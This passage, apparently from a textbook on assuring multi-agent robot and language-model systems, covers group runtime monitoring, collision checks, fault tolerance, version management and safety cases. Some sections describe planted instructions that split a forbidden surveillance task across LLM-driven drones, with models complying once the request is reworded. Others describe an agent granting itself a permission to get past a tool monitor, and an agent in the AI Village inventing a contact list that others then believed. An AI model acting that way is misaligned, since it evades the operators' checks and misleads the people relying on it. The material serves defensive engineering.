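A monitor can't always reach a final verdict on a property during a run. It can detect that a robot has entered the red zone, but it can't conclude that no robot ever will. For "the robot eventually delivers the jacket", it can confirm a delivery but can't rule one out, because the robot may still deliver later. Adding a deadline of ten minutes solves this, because the monitor can then give a definite verdict after ten minutes at most, provided it receives the relevant events.

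### Why a group monitor needs "unknown"

Usually no single computer in a group observes every event directly, so each relies on reports that may arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all.

Suppose three robots may each send up to 500 bytes by radio in a given period, but no more than 900 bytes between them. If each sends 400 bytes, the three local monitors will detect no violation, even though the group has sent 1,200 bytes and exceeded the shared limit. A central monitor that adds up the local monitors' reports will detect this.

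Now suppose the third robot's report never arrives. The reports that did arrive add up to 800 bytes, and a monitor that counts the missing one as zero will wrongly return "satisfied". But "violated" would be a guess too, because the third robot may have sent nothing. If it kept to its own limit, it sent between 0 and 500 bytes:

| Sum of the two reports | Possible total | Verdict on the 900-byte limit |
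|---|---|---|
| 350 | 350 to 850 | Satisfied |
| 800 | 800 to 1,300 | Unknown |
| 950 | 950 to 1,450 | Violated |

The verdict in the top row depends on the silent robot having obeyed its limit. If a fault may have caused the silence, "unknown" is the safer verdict there too.

### A mission rule that no single vehicle breaks

The limits in this example come from *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a military reconnaissance mission with three drones and a ground vehicle. Each has a language model that turns the commander's orders into actions. The orders forbid the group to put together a complete profile of a protected site. An attacker plants a note in the material the models read, telling the vehicles to divide that work among themselves. One records coordinates, another takes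 pictures, and the other two identify communications equipment and access routes.

Each of these actions is allowed by itself. Together the vehicles break the rule about the profile and exceed a shared radio limit, and one also enters a sensitive zone without permission from the command. The local monitors detect none of these violations. In a separate study with real language models, weaker open models followed the planted instruction. The strongest commercial ones refused the request when it was stated openly, but complied when it was reworded or split into harmless-looking pieces.

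A coordinator between the vehicles and the central monitor numbers each vehicle's events before forwarding them, so a jump from 6 to 8 reveals that event 7 got lost on the way. Numbering doesn't help when a vehicle falls silent, because no later number arrives, so a clock at the receiving end flags any vehicle that has been quiet for too long. The team ran the mission with no fault, with one lost report and with one jammed vehicle, which gives nine violations to detect:

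| Monitoring | Reported as violated | Reported as unknown | Wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local monitors only | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Central monitor that ignores missing reports | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Central monitor that tracks missing reports | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Tracking missing reports changed three false all-clears to "unknown", which gives the commander a reason to wait or send another drone, but it did not help the monitor find more violations. Kekatos and colleagues therefore score monitors by the share of real violations that they do not wrongly clear. A monitor that always returned "unknown" would get a perfect score, so the score needs to appear next to the number of unnecessary warnings. That number depends on the clock's time limit. With a limit of 2 seconds, the monitor raised about 2.9 false warnings of silence per mission, and with 5 seconds about 0.5. With 10 seconds it raised none but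 took about 9 seconds to detect a jammed vehicle.

The paper also claims that lost evidence can hide a violation but never create one. This is true of totals and counts, which can only fall when a report goes missing, but not of "entered the zone without permission", because a permitted entry looks forbidden if the message granting permission is lost. The faults described in the tests, a missing observation and a jammed vehicle, do not seem to cover this case. The monitor should also report "unknown" when there is a gap in the command's own messages.

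Numbering does not protect against false reports. In one test, the vehicles reported sending a total of 800 bytes but had sent 1,200, and only an independent radio receiver detected the difference. Kekatos and colleagues describe all these tests as controlled experiments on the design, not estimates of how often it would work in the field.

### Collision checks on eight drones outdoors

In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) used eight quadcopters outdoors to test a monitor that has no central computer. Such tests are rare. Of the 330 recent papers on swarms that they surveyed, 8% included any outdoor experiment, and 1% used more than three drones outdoors.

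Every half second, each drone calculates a box meant to contain every position it could reach in the next four seconds if it continues its current motion. The program starts with the drone's position and velocity, adds a margin for GPS error, and moves each face of the box outwards as far as the drone could travel in one time step. A single four-second step is quick to calculate but makes the box too large, which causes more false alarms, so the program halves the step and repeats the calculation until its 5 milliseconds run out.

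The drone broadcasts its box and the time when the forecast expires. Any drone that receives the box in time checks whether it overlaps its own and, if so, brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear. For two drones heading towards each other, each flying at 10 metres per second, the boxes reach about 40 metres ahead, so they first overlap about four seconds before a collision. A drone that turns sharply just after a broadcast may leave its box, and the others will not have a corrected box until a later message reaches them.

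In the trials, the drones followed a target on the ground until the ground station ordered them all to the same point at the same height. The monitor detected all 140 forced collisions an average of 3.2 seconds ahead, and no drones collided. At 10 metres per second, that leaves 32 metres for braking, which requires a deceleration of only about 1.6 metres per second squared. This calculation uses the average warning time, but the shortest matters more for safety.

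If the 140 tests were independent, the earlier formula for clean runs would give an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate. But they come from only six deployments of the swarm, and drones in the same deployment share the weather, the radio conditions and the command that sends them together. If only the deployments count as independent, the upper limit is 39%.

The longest times show that the radio was a much bigger problem than the calculations:

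| Task | Longest time, first phase | Longest time, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate a box | 16 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Decode another drone's box and compare it | about 0.14 ms | about 0.8 ms |
| Deliver a message | 970 ms | 2,772 ms |

At first, the program began another round of halving whenever any time was left, so it overran its 5-millisecond limit. For the second phase, the team changed it to predict whether it could finish the next round. Messages usually took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, but the slowest arrived with only 1.2 seconds of its forecast left. On average, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have.

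Phillips and colleagues compensate for lost messages by sending more of them. If 40% disappear independently, at least one of five gets through with a probability of 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%. The fifth message leaves four checking periods after the first, and the drone still needs time to receive it and brake. So

4 × checking period + delivery time + stopping time ≤ look-ahead.

The paper's formula leaves out the stopping time and adds the delivery time to the look-ahead, although the paper's preceding steps imply subtracting it. With a look-ahead of 4 seconds, a delivery time of 0.5 seconds and an assumed stopping time of 1.5 seconds, the period can be at most 0.5 seconds, the value used in the paper. With the slowest delivery time, no period is short enough.

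A longer look-ahead gives the drones more chances to communicate, but it enlarges the boxes and causes false alarms in close formation. A shorter period or a larger swarm puts more messages on a radio channel that already loses 40% of them. Phillips and colleagues calculate that each drone's processor could keep up with a swarm of 3,968 drones, but stress that the radio would fail long before that. With the longest times from the second phase, the same formula gives about 630 drones.

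The 99% figure also depends on message losses being independent. If something blocks one drone's signal for three seconds, all five messages may be lost together. The drones then carry on, because they treat a missing box as a sign of no danger.

Under a stricter rule that returns "unknown" and brakes after five missing messages in a row, some drone would be braking much of the time if 40% of messages were lost independently. The eight drones have 56 one-way links, so the chance that at least one link has just lost five messages in a row would be about 44% at any moment. At 10% losses, the chance would be below 0.1%. A better radio would therefore help this swarm more than the stricter rule.

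### Checking an agent's actions before they take effect

Language-model agents often act through software tools, so a monitor can check a tool call before it takes effect. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a single simulated agent that organises medical evacuations. The system tries each call on a copy of the simulated world, where monitors check locations, the order and timing of events, and text content. If the combined verdict is "violated", the system discards the copy and refuses the call, so the monitors also act as a shield.

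In one scenario, the agent obtains a protected medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and adds ammunition to the load in the free-text part of the manifest. The aircraft breaks the conditions of the marking only when it crosses the line. To refuse the crossing, the system has to combine the aircraft's location, the earlier grant of the marking and the wording of the manifest.

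Kekatos and colleagues designed nine attacks. Seven succeeded against any single kind of monitor, and three succeeded against the best pair. None succeeded when the system used all three kinds and also refused suspected violations. In 400 randomly varied scenarios for each of two applications, the full system missed no attack and refused no legitimate run. These results somewhat overstate the system's performance, because the same team wrote the rules and the attacks. The content monitor looks for a fixed list of words, so an attacker could get past it by paraphrasing.

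Refusing actions can prevent the agent from completing its task. In another 400 simulated missions, a planner that had no information about the release rules had to deliver a casualty's record. Without monitoring, it always delivered the record but broke a rule in 77.0% of missions. With monitoring, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85.0% of missions; in the rest, it could not reach any permitted destination.

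In a test with a small language model and planted instructions, there were six violations in 12 missions without monitoring and none in 12 missions with it. Twelve missions are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 24% with monitoring.

The team also found two ways around its own monitor. Three tools could bypass the location check and place a record in a forbidden location, and the agent could grant itself the permission that a rule required. The team closed both gaps and added a test that tries to put a record in a forbidden location with every tool that can place one. In a multi-agent system, engineers would also have to stop agents from granting one another permissions without authority.

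### Choosing a fallback for the group

A response that is safe for one agent can be dangerous when many agents choose it at once:

| Response | When it helps | How it can go wrong in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Positions are uncertain or messages are late | Agents behind bunch up |
| Separate | Two agents are about to collide | An agent turns away from one neighbour and into another |
| Return to base | The battery is low or the task has failed | All the agents head for the same place |
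| Hand over to a person | The decision needs judgement | Many requests arrive together and form a queue |
| Stop | Danger is immediate and standing still is safe | Agents block a road or an exit, or run out of power |

Stopping can cause problems, though it seems the most cautious choice. The San Francisco taxis added to the congestion while they waited for instructions. If the cloakroom robots all stop when the fire alarm sounds, some may block the exit. A quadcopter that hovers while waiting for an all-clear keeps using its battery, and it may never receive the all-clear if the ground link has failed. If a language-model agent stops after making a payment but before recording it, another agent may pay again.

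Returning to base has a different problem, because drones sent to the same point can collide. Phillips and colleagues forced collisions in their trials by ordering every drone to one point. A safer fallback assigns each drone its own height and place in the landing order before take-off, so that it still works if the radio fails.

The designer should therefore define a safe state for the whole group and not just for each agent. In the cloakroom, this could mean every robot stands still outside the red and amber zones and leaves a clear path to the exit. The designer must then show that the group can reach this state from any situation in which the fallback may start. Suppose eight drones share one landing pad and each takes 45 seconds to land. The last one lands after six minutes, so a low-battery warning with five minutes left comes too late.

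Some agents may not receive the order. If each drone independently misses 40% of radio transmissions, sending the order once would reach all eight with a probability of 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. Sending it ten times would raise this to 99.9%. Until every drone has received the order, some may be landing while others continue the mission, so the fallback must keep them apart.

To test the fallback, engineers can trigger it at random moments in simulation and measure how long the group takes to reach the safe state and whether it breaks any safety rule on the way. They should also trigger it in difficult conditions, such as when a robot has broken down in a doorway, half the group has missed the order or the agents are reorganising. About 300 runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in simulation is below 1%. Physical trials should follow.

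The return to service also needs testing. In the drone trials, the original mission resumed after the all-clear. If a faulty command is still active at that point, the drones will set off towards each other again.

### Layered guarantees for language-model agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose dividing the safety checks on a language-model agent into three layers, each with its own probability of success. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. Before the robot moves, the user layer checks that its plan fits the request and the home's rules. The operational layer uses sensor data to check that the robot is approved for the current conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, the functional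 layer limits its speed and force and keeps it from colliding with anyone.

They argue that no single check can replace these layers, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. This is a good reason for separate checks, but it doesn't show that the three layers are enough.

If the layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three succeed together with a probability of at least

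p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

however their failures are related. With 99% for each, the minimum is 97%. The exact probability is p₁, times the probability that the operational layer succeeds when the user layer has, times the probability that the functional layer succeeds when both of the others have.

The paper also gives a higher minimum, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This formula is wrong when all three can fail at once. Suppose the layers share a language model, and all three fail together in 1% of tasks but never separately. The true probability of success is 99%, but the formula gives 97% + 3 × 1% = 100%. Adding only two of the three pairs gives a valid minimum, here 99%. The error matters because Bensalem and colleagues expect layers that share a model to fail together.

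The proposal assumes that the request comes from an authorised person, and that each layer guarantees everything the next one relies on. Its weakest assumption is that somebody can estimate the probabilities. To show that one layer succeeds 99.9% of the time, engineers would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, under realistic conditions. But each step of a language-model agent depends on the text before it, conditions change after deployment, and a new version of the model requires new estimates. Bensalem and colleagues list these as open problems.

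The guarantee covers only a single agent, even when the estimates are accurate. In the reconnaissance mission, the four vehicles broke the shared radio limit although each stayed within its own limit. Bensalem and colleagues suggest an extra layer that traces every message between agents back to a person with the authority to send it. This layer might have stopped the planted instruction, but it would not add up the four vehicles' radio traffic.

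## Managing agents as they join, fail, change and leave

The tests, proofs and monitors described so far apply to particular agents running particular software. To rely on them, an operator has to know which agents are in the system now, what each one is running and what it may do. One way to keep track is to divide an agent's time in the system into stages, with a check at each:

| Stage | What the operator must know | Check |
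|---|---|---|
| Admission | The agent's identity and owner, its exact version, and any learned state it brings with it | All of these match an approved list |
| Trial | Which permissions the agent has, and how it behaves with the current members | It completes set tasks among them with limited permissions |
| Full duty | Its current permissions, and anything it has learned since the trial | Monitors find no violations, and its version and learned state still match the record |
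| Degraded duty | Which functions have failed and which still work | The working functions cannot hold up other agents |
| Update | The old and new versions, and whether learned state carries over | The new version works with every version still in service |
| Withdrawal | Unfinished tasks, objects or passes the agent holds, and helpers it has started | Another agent has accepted each task |
| Retirement | Which records to keep, which to erase and which permissions to cancel | None of its passwords or keys work, and none of its programs are running |

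The order of the stages can vary. For example, a robot with a worn wheel may go from degraded duty to withdrawal, then back to a trial after a repair.

### Identity and permissions

Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of an agent its own identity, linked to a named owner. If ten copies of a booking agent share one account, the operator cannot tell from the log which copy made a bad booking, and cannot block that copy without blocking the other nine.

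A version number does not fully identify an agent that learns. Two cloakroom robots may run the same program but have learned different maps of the room. Two language-model agents may use the same model but have different instructions, tools or stored memories. The operator should save a copy of the learned state that passed the trial, so engineers can later find out what has changed.

Limiting a new agent's permissions during a trial may not be enough to contain it. Reid and colleagues describe the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its permission at the request of an agent that lacks it. For example, a new agent that is not allowed to issue refunds could ask an established one to issue them. The established agent should therefore check whether the person behind the original request had the authority, and not treat another agent's request as proof.

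Permissions can also change during a task. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. It should have checked again just before committing the money.

### Membership, position and organisation

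Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of change in a running multi-agent system. He calls them temporal, spatial and organisational dynamism. Each affects different evidence:

| What changes | Sifakis's example | Evidence to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Delivery robots join a fleet, break down and get replaced | Tests with a fixed number of agents, limits on queues, and the share of faulty agents |
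| Position | The robots form temporary clusters as they move | Radio contact, crowding, and rules about particular places |
| Organisation | Cars join or leave a platoon, in which the first and last have special roles | Hazard analyses for each role, permissions, and proofs that assume fixed links |

One event can cause all three changes. If the first car in a platoon breaks down, the platoon loses a member, a gap opens and another car has to take the lead. An operator who records this only as "one car fewer" may overlook that the new leader has never passed a test in that role.

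*A Multi-Agent Framework for Dependable Adaptation of Evolving System Architectures* (Johnson, Sinha and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to limit how much of a system needs checking again after a change. The system is arranged as a tree of components, each with its own formal model and requirement. The check of a larger component relies on the results for the smaller ones inside it. The software repeats the check for the affected component, then for each larger component that contains it.

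Suppose 20 cloakroom robots work in four teams of five. The first verification takes 25 checks: 20 for the robots, four for the teams and one for the swarm. Replacing a robot takes three checks, one each for the new robot, its team and the swarm. The operator can skip some of these by stopping at the first component that still meets its requirement. This works only if the team is certain to meet its requirement whenever all its robots meet theirs.

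Johnson and colleagues also repeat the checks when a component leaves. Gordon showed that removing a step from a verified plan is safe, but removing a whole agent can be unsafe because the other agents may be waiting for something that only that agent would have done.

### Proving properties when agents come and go

The proofs for swarms of any size fix the number of agents at the start of each run. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, drop this assumption. In their model, one of three things happens at each step:

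- all the agents present act together;
- one agent joins, in a fixed initial state and with an identity number that no agent has had before;
- one agent leaves, and the model deletes it.

Agents may join or leave at any moment, but only a finite number join during each run. The requirements can refer to whether an agent is still present, as in "a robot that reaches the target area stays there for as long as it remains in the system".

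The general problem is undecidable, as it is for groups whose size stays fixed during a run. The proof again uses the agents as a machine's memory, and it works even though agents may leave at any moment, removing part of that memory.

The problem becomes solvable if, as in the threshold proofs, each agent responds only to *which* actions the others perform. Kouvaros and colleagues add two states to the agent template, "not yet joined" and "left". A group of n extended agents can then reproduce any run in which at most n agents join. A proof that holds for every n therefore covers every run of the open system, so engineers can use the existing methods for verifying groups of any size.

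For systems in which one action happens at a time, the problem is still undecidable, but a partial procedure sometimes gives an answer. A cutoff for the original system also applies to the open version under certain conditions, mainly that a newcomer waits until the next step that all the agents take together and is then in the same state as an agent that was already there.

Both methods assume that a newcomer starts in the fixed initial state, but a robot that arrives with a worn wheel or a map from another building does not. The proof covers only agents that match the template, so the admission check matters for the proof as well as for security.

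Kouvaros and colleagues tested their software on two examples. In the first, robots drive along a track with four positions, using a sensor that may be wrong by one position. They should stop at position 2 or 3 and never reach position 4. The software built a model with 1.49 million states in 30 seconds and confirmed all three requirements for any number of robots joining and leaving. But none of the requirements concerns robots getting in one another's way, so we can learn little about crowding from this example.

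The second example is the tunnel with a traffic light. The software confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel at once, but it also found that the light can stay red forever. The light turns green only when a train drives out of the tunnel, so it stays red if a train leaves the *system* while inside. With a fixed number of trains, the light always turned green again.

Turning the light green whenever a train disappears from the system would fix this in the model but could cause a collision on a real railway. The model no longer counts a deleted train as being in the tunnel, but a real train that has merely lost radio contact would still be there. The same problem arises when the cloakroom robot breaks down in the amber zone while holding the only pass. The model needs a separate state for "broken but still in the way", and the operator should release the pass only after a sensor or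 a person has confirmed that the zone is empty.

### What share of faulty robots a swarm can tolerate

In *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017) ask how many broken robots a swarm can contain before it stops meeting its requirements. They write a second agent template that can do everything a healthy robot does but may also go wrong at any step, for example when a value in its memory gets stuck, flips or changes at random.

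The number of robots is unknown, so the engineer sets the proportion that may be faulty. If that is one in four, the model begins with an enrolment phase that admits one potentially faulty robot for every three healthy ones. The swarm starts work only after enrolment. An existing model checker for groups of any size is used to check this model, and a successful proof covers every possible timing of the faults.

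The method was applied to the Alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together, with robots moving on a 5 × 5 wrap-around grid. A faulty robot might keep going in the wrong direction, miscount its neighbours or fail to switch between its two modes of movement. The requirement was that every healthy robot knows it will be in contact with enough others again and again.

With one faulty robot in four, the swarm met the requirement at every size. With one in three, it failed both that requirement and a weaker one, that it eventually recover from a fault. Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the algorithm tolerates these faults when fewer than 33% of the robots are faulty. The results support only the claim that it tolerates up to 25% and fails at 33%, because they tested no ratio in between. The method accepts only ratios of one in a whole number, so it cannot test three in ten.

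This gap can matter when healthy robots leave. In a swarm of 20 with five faulty robots, exactly 25% are faulty. If four healthy robots leave to recharge, five of the remaining 16 are faulty, or 31%. The operator then has no proof either way, even though no more robots have failed.

The result is also surprising because the 2015 analysis of the same algorithm found that even healthy robots on a 5 × 5 grid could lose one another permanently. The starting conditions may explain the difference. In the 2015 counterexample, two robots set off east and one west, while the 2017 robots start in contact and between them head in every direction. If that is the reason, the 25% figure may not apply to a swarm that starts differently or gains members later.

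The list of faults also leaves out a robot that has stopped moving but still sends normal signals. This may be among the worst faults, since one such robot held the swarm in place in the earlier example.

### When spare robots help

The usual argument for a swarm's reliability is that it has robots to spare. Suppose each robot gets through an evening without failing with probability 0.9, and the cloakroom needs at least eight working robots. If failures are independent, a group of n robots does its job with probability

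R(n) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to n.

For ten robots, this adds the probabilities of ten, nine and eight working robots: 34.9% + 38.7% + 19.4% ≈ 93%. With 12 robots, the probability is about 99.6%. If a job needs all ten robots, it is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Sifakis makes the same calculation for an AI agent that has to get ten queries right in a row.

Winfield and Nembrini point out in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers often claim that swarms are robust but less often support this with analysis or experiments. The calculation above depends on two assumptions. The first is that nothing makes many robots fail together. If there is a 1% chance that a faulty update disables the whole fleet, adding spares cannot raise reliability above 99%.

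Spare language-model agents are especially likely to fail together. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

The other assumption, that a broken robot merely stops contributing, is roughly true of complete failures, which do a swarm little harm, as Millard (2016) explains in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*. But a partly failed robot can disrupt the others, and adding more robots does not solve the problem.

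A small change to the calculation shows why. Suppose one failure in five is partial, so that each robot has an 8% chance of failing completely and a 2% chance of failing in a way that holds up the whole group. The cloakroom now needs at least eight working robots *and* no partly failed ones:

| Number of robots | All failures are complete | One failure in five holds up the group |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% | 43% |
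| 10 | 93% | 78% |
| 12 | 99.6% | 78% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 67% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 13% |

Up to 11 robots, the benefit of another spare outweighs the risk that it will block the rest. After that the risk is greater, and in a large group the reliability is close to 0.98ⁿ. These figures are invented and describe the worst case, since a real robot with broken wheels might hold up only its neighbours. But Bjerknes and Winfield found a similar effect in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, which combined reliability models with trials in which they deliberately caused failures. With the worst kind of partly failed robot, overall reliability fell quickly as the swarm grew.

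Finding partly failed robots therefore helps more than adding healthy ones. If the cloakroom could detect nine out of ten partly failed robots in time and make them harmless, the reliability of 12 robots would rise from 78% to about 97%.

A faulty robot may be unable to detect its own fault, for example if its sensor is broken. Millard studies exogenous detection, in which the evidence comes from outside the faulty robot. A neighbour might notice that a robot reports driving at 1 metre per second but has not moved for five seconds. A rule that flags this mismatch also needs a test for false alarms, because often removing healthy robots uses up the spares.

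Switching off a faulty robot's radio stops it from attracting the others, but also removes it from the operator's display and from any collision check that relies on broadcasts. It would be better for the robot to keep broadcasting its position with a different message, such as "broken, go round me". The other robots can then ignore it when deciding where to go but still avoid hitting it.

*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes predicting faults from a robot's gradual decline and acting before it fails. Suppose the top speed of a robot in the cloakroom has fallen from 2 to 1.4 metres per second in six weeks, and a robot slower than 1 metre per second holds up the rest. At that rate, it will reach the limit in about four weeks. The operator can repair it on a quiet day, before it gets stuck in a doorway during an event. This would not help with sudden faults, such as a snapped cable.

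### Updates and mixed versions

An operator who updates robots one at a time runs a mix of software versions until the last robot is updated. These versions can clash even when each works well on its own. Reid and colleagues warn that agents from different organisations may use the same message format but attach different meanings to a field such as "deadline". The same can happen between versions of the cloakroom software. If version 2 uses "deadline" for the time a jacket must reach the guest, but version 1 uses it for the time the jacket must leave the store, robots running the two versions will exchange valid messages but deliver jackets late.

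Suppose robots hand jackets to one another, and the operator wants to release version 3 while some robots still run versions 1 and 2:

| Robot that gives the jacket | Version 1 receives | Version 2 receives | Version 3 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | already tested | already tested | new test |
| **Version 2** | already tested | already tested | new test |
| **Version 3** | new test | new test | new test |

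With v software versions there are v² combinations of giver and receiver, and the newest version adds 2v − 1 of these. If the robots also come in two hardware models, three software versions make six types of robot and 36 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that each combination fails in less than 1% of handovers takes about 300 runs without a failure per combination, or 10,800 in all. An operator can reduce the testing by retiring version 1 before releasing version 3, which leaves three new combinations to test within each hardware model instead of five.

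Tests of pairs can miss a doorway jam that happens only with three robots. Engineers can also test whole fleets with different mixes of versions. If it doesn't matter which robots have the update, 20 otherwise identical robots have only 21 possible mixes of two versions, from none updated to all 20. With three versions, there are 231.

A staged release installs an update on a few robots first, which limits the damage if the update is bad but also slows the collection of evidence about its reliability. To be 95% confident that a robot with the new version breaks down less than once in 1,000 hours, the operator needs about 3,000 hours of operation without a breakdown. One robot working six hours a day would take 500 days to reach that total, while 20 robots would take 25.

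For failures that involve two robots, the number of updated robots matters even more. If robots in a large fleet meet at random, the share of meetings between two updated robots is the square of the share updated:

| Share of robots updated | Two old robots meet | An old and a new robot meet | Two new robots meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

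A month without trouble with 10% of robots updated is therefore weak evidence about the full release, when every meeting will be between two updated robots. If the new version makes robots go first at a narrow passage, two such robots will rarely meet there until the update has spread. The operator can find the problem earlier by running a separate trial with only updated robots. Even then, a staged release may miss failures that occur only in rare conditions, such as the San Francisco blackout.

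Before releasing a new version, the operator should decide which results will stop the release and make sure that the old version can be restored. Reid and colleagues recommend saving an agent's state at intervals during long tasks, so that the operator can return the agent to the last state known to be good. Restoring the agent does not undo its actions, so it may repeat a payment unless the payment system detects the repeated task number.

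Rolling back to an old program can also fail if that program cannot read the data the new one has stored. Engineers must then either discard what the agent has learned since the update or convert it to the old format, and the conversion needs its own test. A fleet also runs both versions for a time during a rollback, so mixed combinations must be safe then as well as during an update.

*A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (Sifakis, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that automatic updates to safety-critical vehicle software break the traditional rule that a certified product must stay unchanged. Regulators therefore need rules for approving such changes.

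### Leaving without loose ends

A withdrawn agent may still be responsible for unfinished work. If the cloakroom cancels a robot's task before another robot accepts it, a jacket may stay in a box that no robot is looking for. If the second robot accepts the task before the first has stopped, both may set off for the same shelf. A central record that assigns each task to exactly one robot prevents both problems, provided robots check it before acting. If a robot breaks down while carrying a jacket, the record should also include the jacket's location, since it will have to be collected from there.

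A language-model agent may have started helpers that keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent should also shut down its helpers, and any helpers they started in turn. In case the shutdown message gets lost, they suggest a time limit on every agent and a cap on the number running. For example, each helper could stop unless its supervisor renews its permission to run every ten minutes. With three levels of helpers, the last level would stop within about 30 minutes of the supervisor stopping. A drone should land when its time runs out rather than switch off its motors.

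An agent that has been offline for a while should not go straight back to full duty. Sifakis notes that agents may reappear after a fault. A robot that returns after an hour may have an old map, an old version and a wrong record of which agent holds the pass for the amber zone. It should update all of these and repeat at least part of the admission check.

When the operator retires an agent, they cancel its passwords and keys and never reuse its identity. Otherwise a late message for the old robot could reach the new one, or the new one could inherit permissions that nobody meant to give it. Investigators may need the log of the agent's actions, but the operator should erase guests' personal details from its memory once there is no reason to keep them. The agent's learned map could help a successor, but if a faulty sensor distorted the map, copying it would spread the error through the fleet.

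Agents also leave things behind in shared storage. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents from several companies work together using shared files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, could not find the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the other agents then took as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching, more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

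The operators banned o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months. Reid and colleagues call the ban a genuine remedy, but one that came after the damage and applied only on that platform. A ban also does not delete an empty file that another agent made, or correct what other agents have stored in their memories. To clean up after a retired agent, the operator needs a record of who created each file and on what evidence, and has to use it to trace everything that other agents built on the retired agent's work.

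## Justifying deployment and approving later changes

An operator who knows exactly which agents are running may still need permission to run them. A regulator, an insurer or the building's owner has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and certification is the formal version of this decision. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's check that a system complies with regulations, and describes this check as a legal assessment, not a scientific one.

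Certifying bodies usually rely on standards, but Fisher and colleagues find that most standards contain little about autonomy. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on AERoS that the ISO standards for robots cover individual machines but not the safety of a swarm. The developer of a swarm therefore has to explain why the group is safe enough, rather than just work through a checklist.

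### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Developers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which Kelly developed in 1998. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, list its six main elements. In the table, each has an example from the cloakroom and a doubt that a reviewer should raise:

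| Element | Cloakroom example | Doubt to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No robot enters the red zone by the fire exit | Does the claim cover the whole group, and for how long? |
| Strategy | Deal with each hazard in turn | Could two hazards that are tolerable separately occur together? |
| Evidence | 1,000 simulated trials | Would the trials have gone differently if the claim were false? |
| Context | Five robots on a dry floor | Will the operator keep to these conditions on a busy night? |
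| Assumption | The beacon at the exit works | Who would notice if it stopped working? |
| Justification | A 1% risk per event is acceptable | Who accepted this risk, and who bears it? |

Yan and colleagues adapt an example from the notation's literature in which the top claim is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. Part of the argument addresses each identified hazard and depends on the assumption that engineers have identified all of them. This assumption deserves the most scrutiny for a system with emergent behaviour, because evidence about the listed hazards cannot support it.

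At a workshop in September 2024, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for aviation, nuclear power and workplace safety, discussed what they want in a safety case for an autonomous robot. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) summarises their answers. A case should cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. It should show that operators can intervene and that the safety system is independent of the AI. Developers should test in restricted settings before wider deployment, and provide more evidence for more complex robots. The workshop's examples were inspection jobs for one or a few robots, so its advice does not settle how to judge a large group.

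### The six stages of AERoS

AERoS is a process for building a swarm's safety case while engineers develop the swarm. It adapts AMLAS, guidance from the University of York for machine-learning components trained on labelled examples before release. Both processes have six stages. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a template argument with the evidence they have gathered, and the six arguments together form the safety case.

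| Stage of AERoS | What the engineers do | Example from the cloakroom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describe the swarm, its surroundings and its hazards, and assign safety requirements to the whole swarm | Robots may block critical paths |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable limits, then check the limits by review and simulation | Fewer than 10% of robots stand still outside the delivery site |
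| 3. Data | Decide what the tests must cover, what each robot can know and how to score results | A box counts as delivered only if all four feet are in the delivery zone and no robot is touching it |
| 4. Behaviour | Choose rules for one robot and test how well the group performs | A lower top speed reduces hard collisions |
| 5. Verification | Check the group against each safety requirement with a suitable method | Physical or simulated tests for broken motors, a probabilistic model for time spent standing still |
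| 6. Deployment | Install the swarm, record expected differences between tests and reality, and test again in realistic conditions | A trial in a storage area where robots cannot get in the way of the emergency services |

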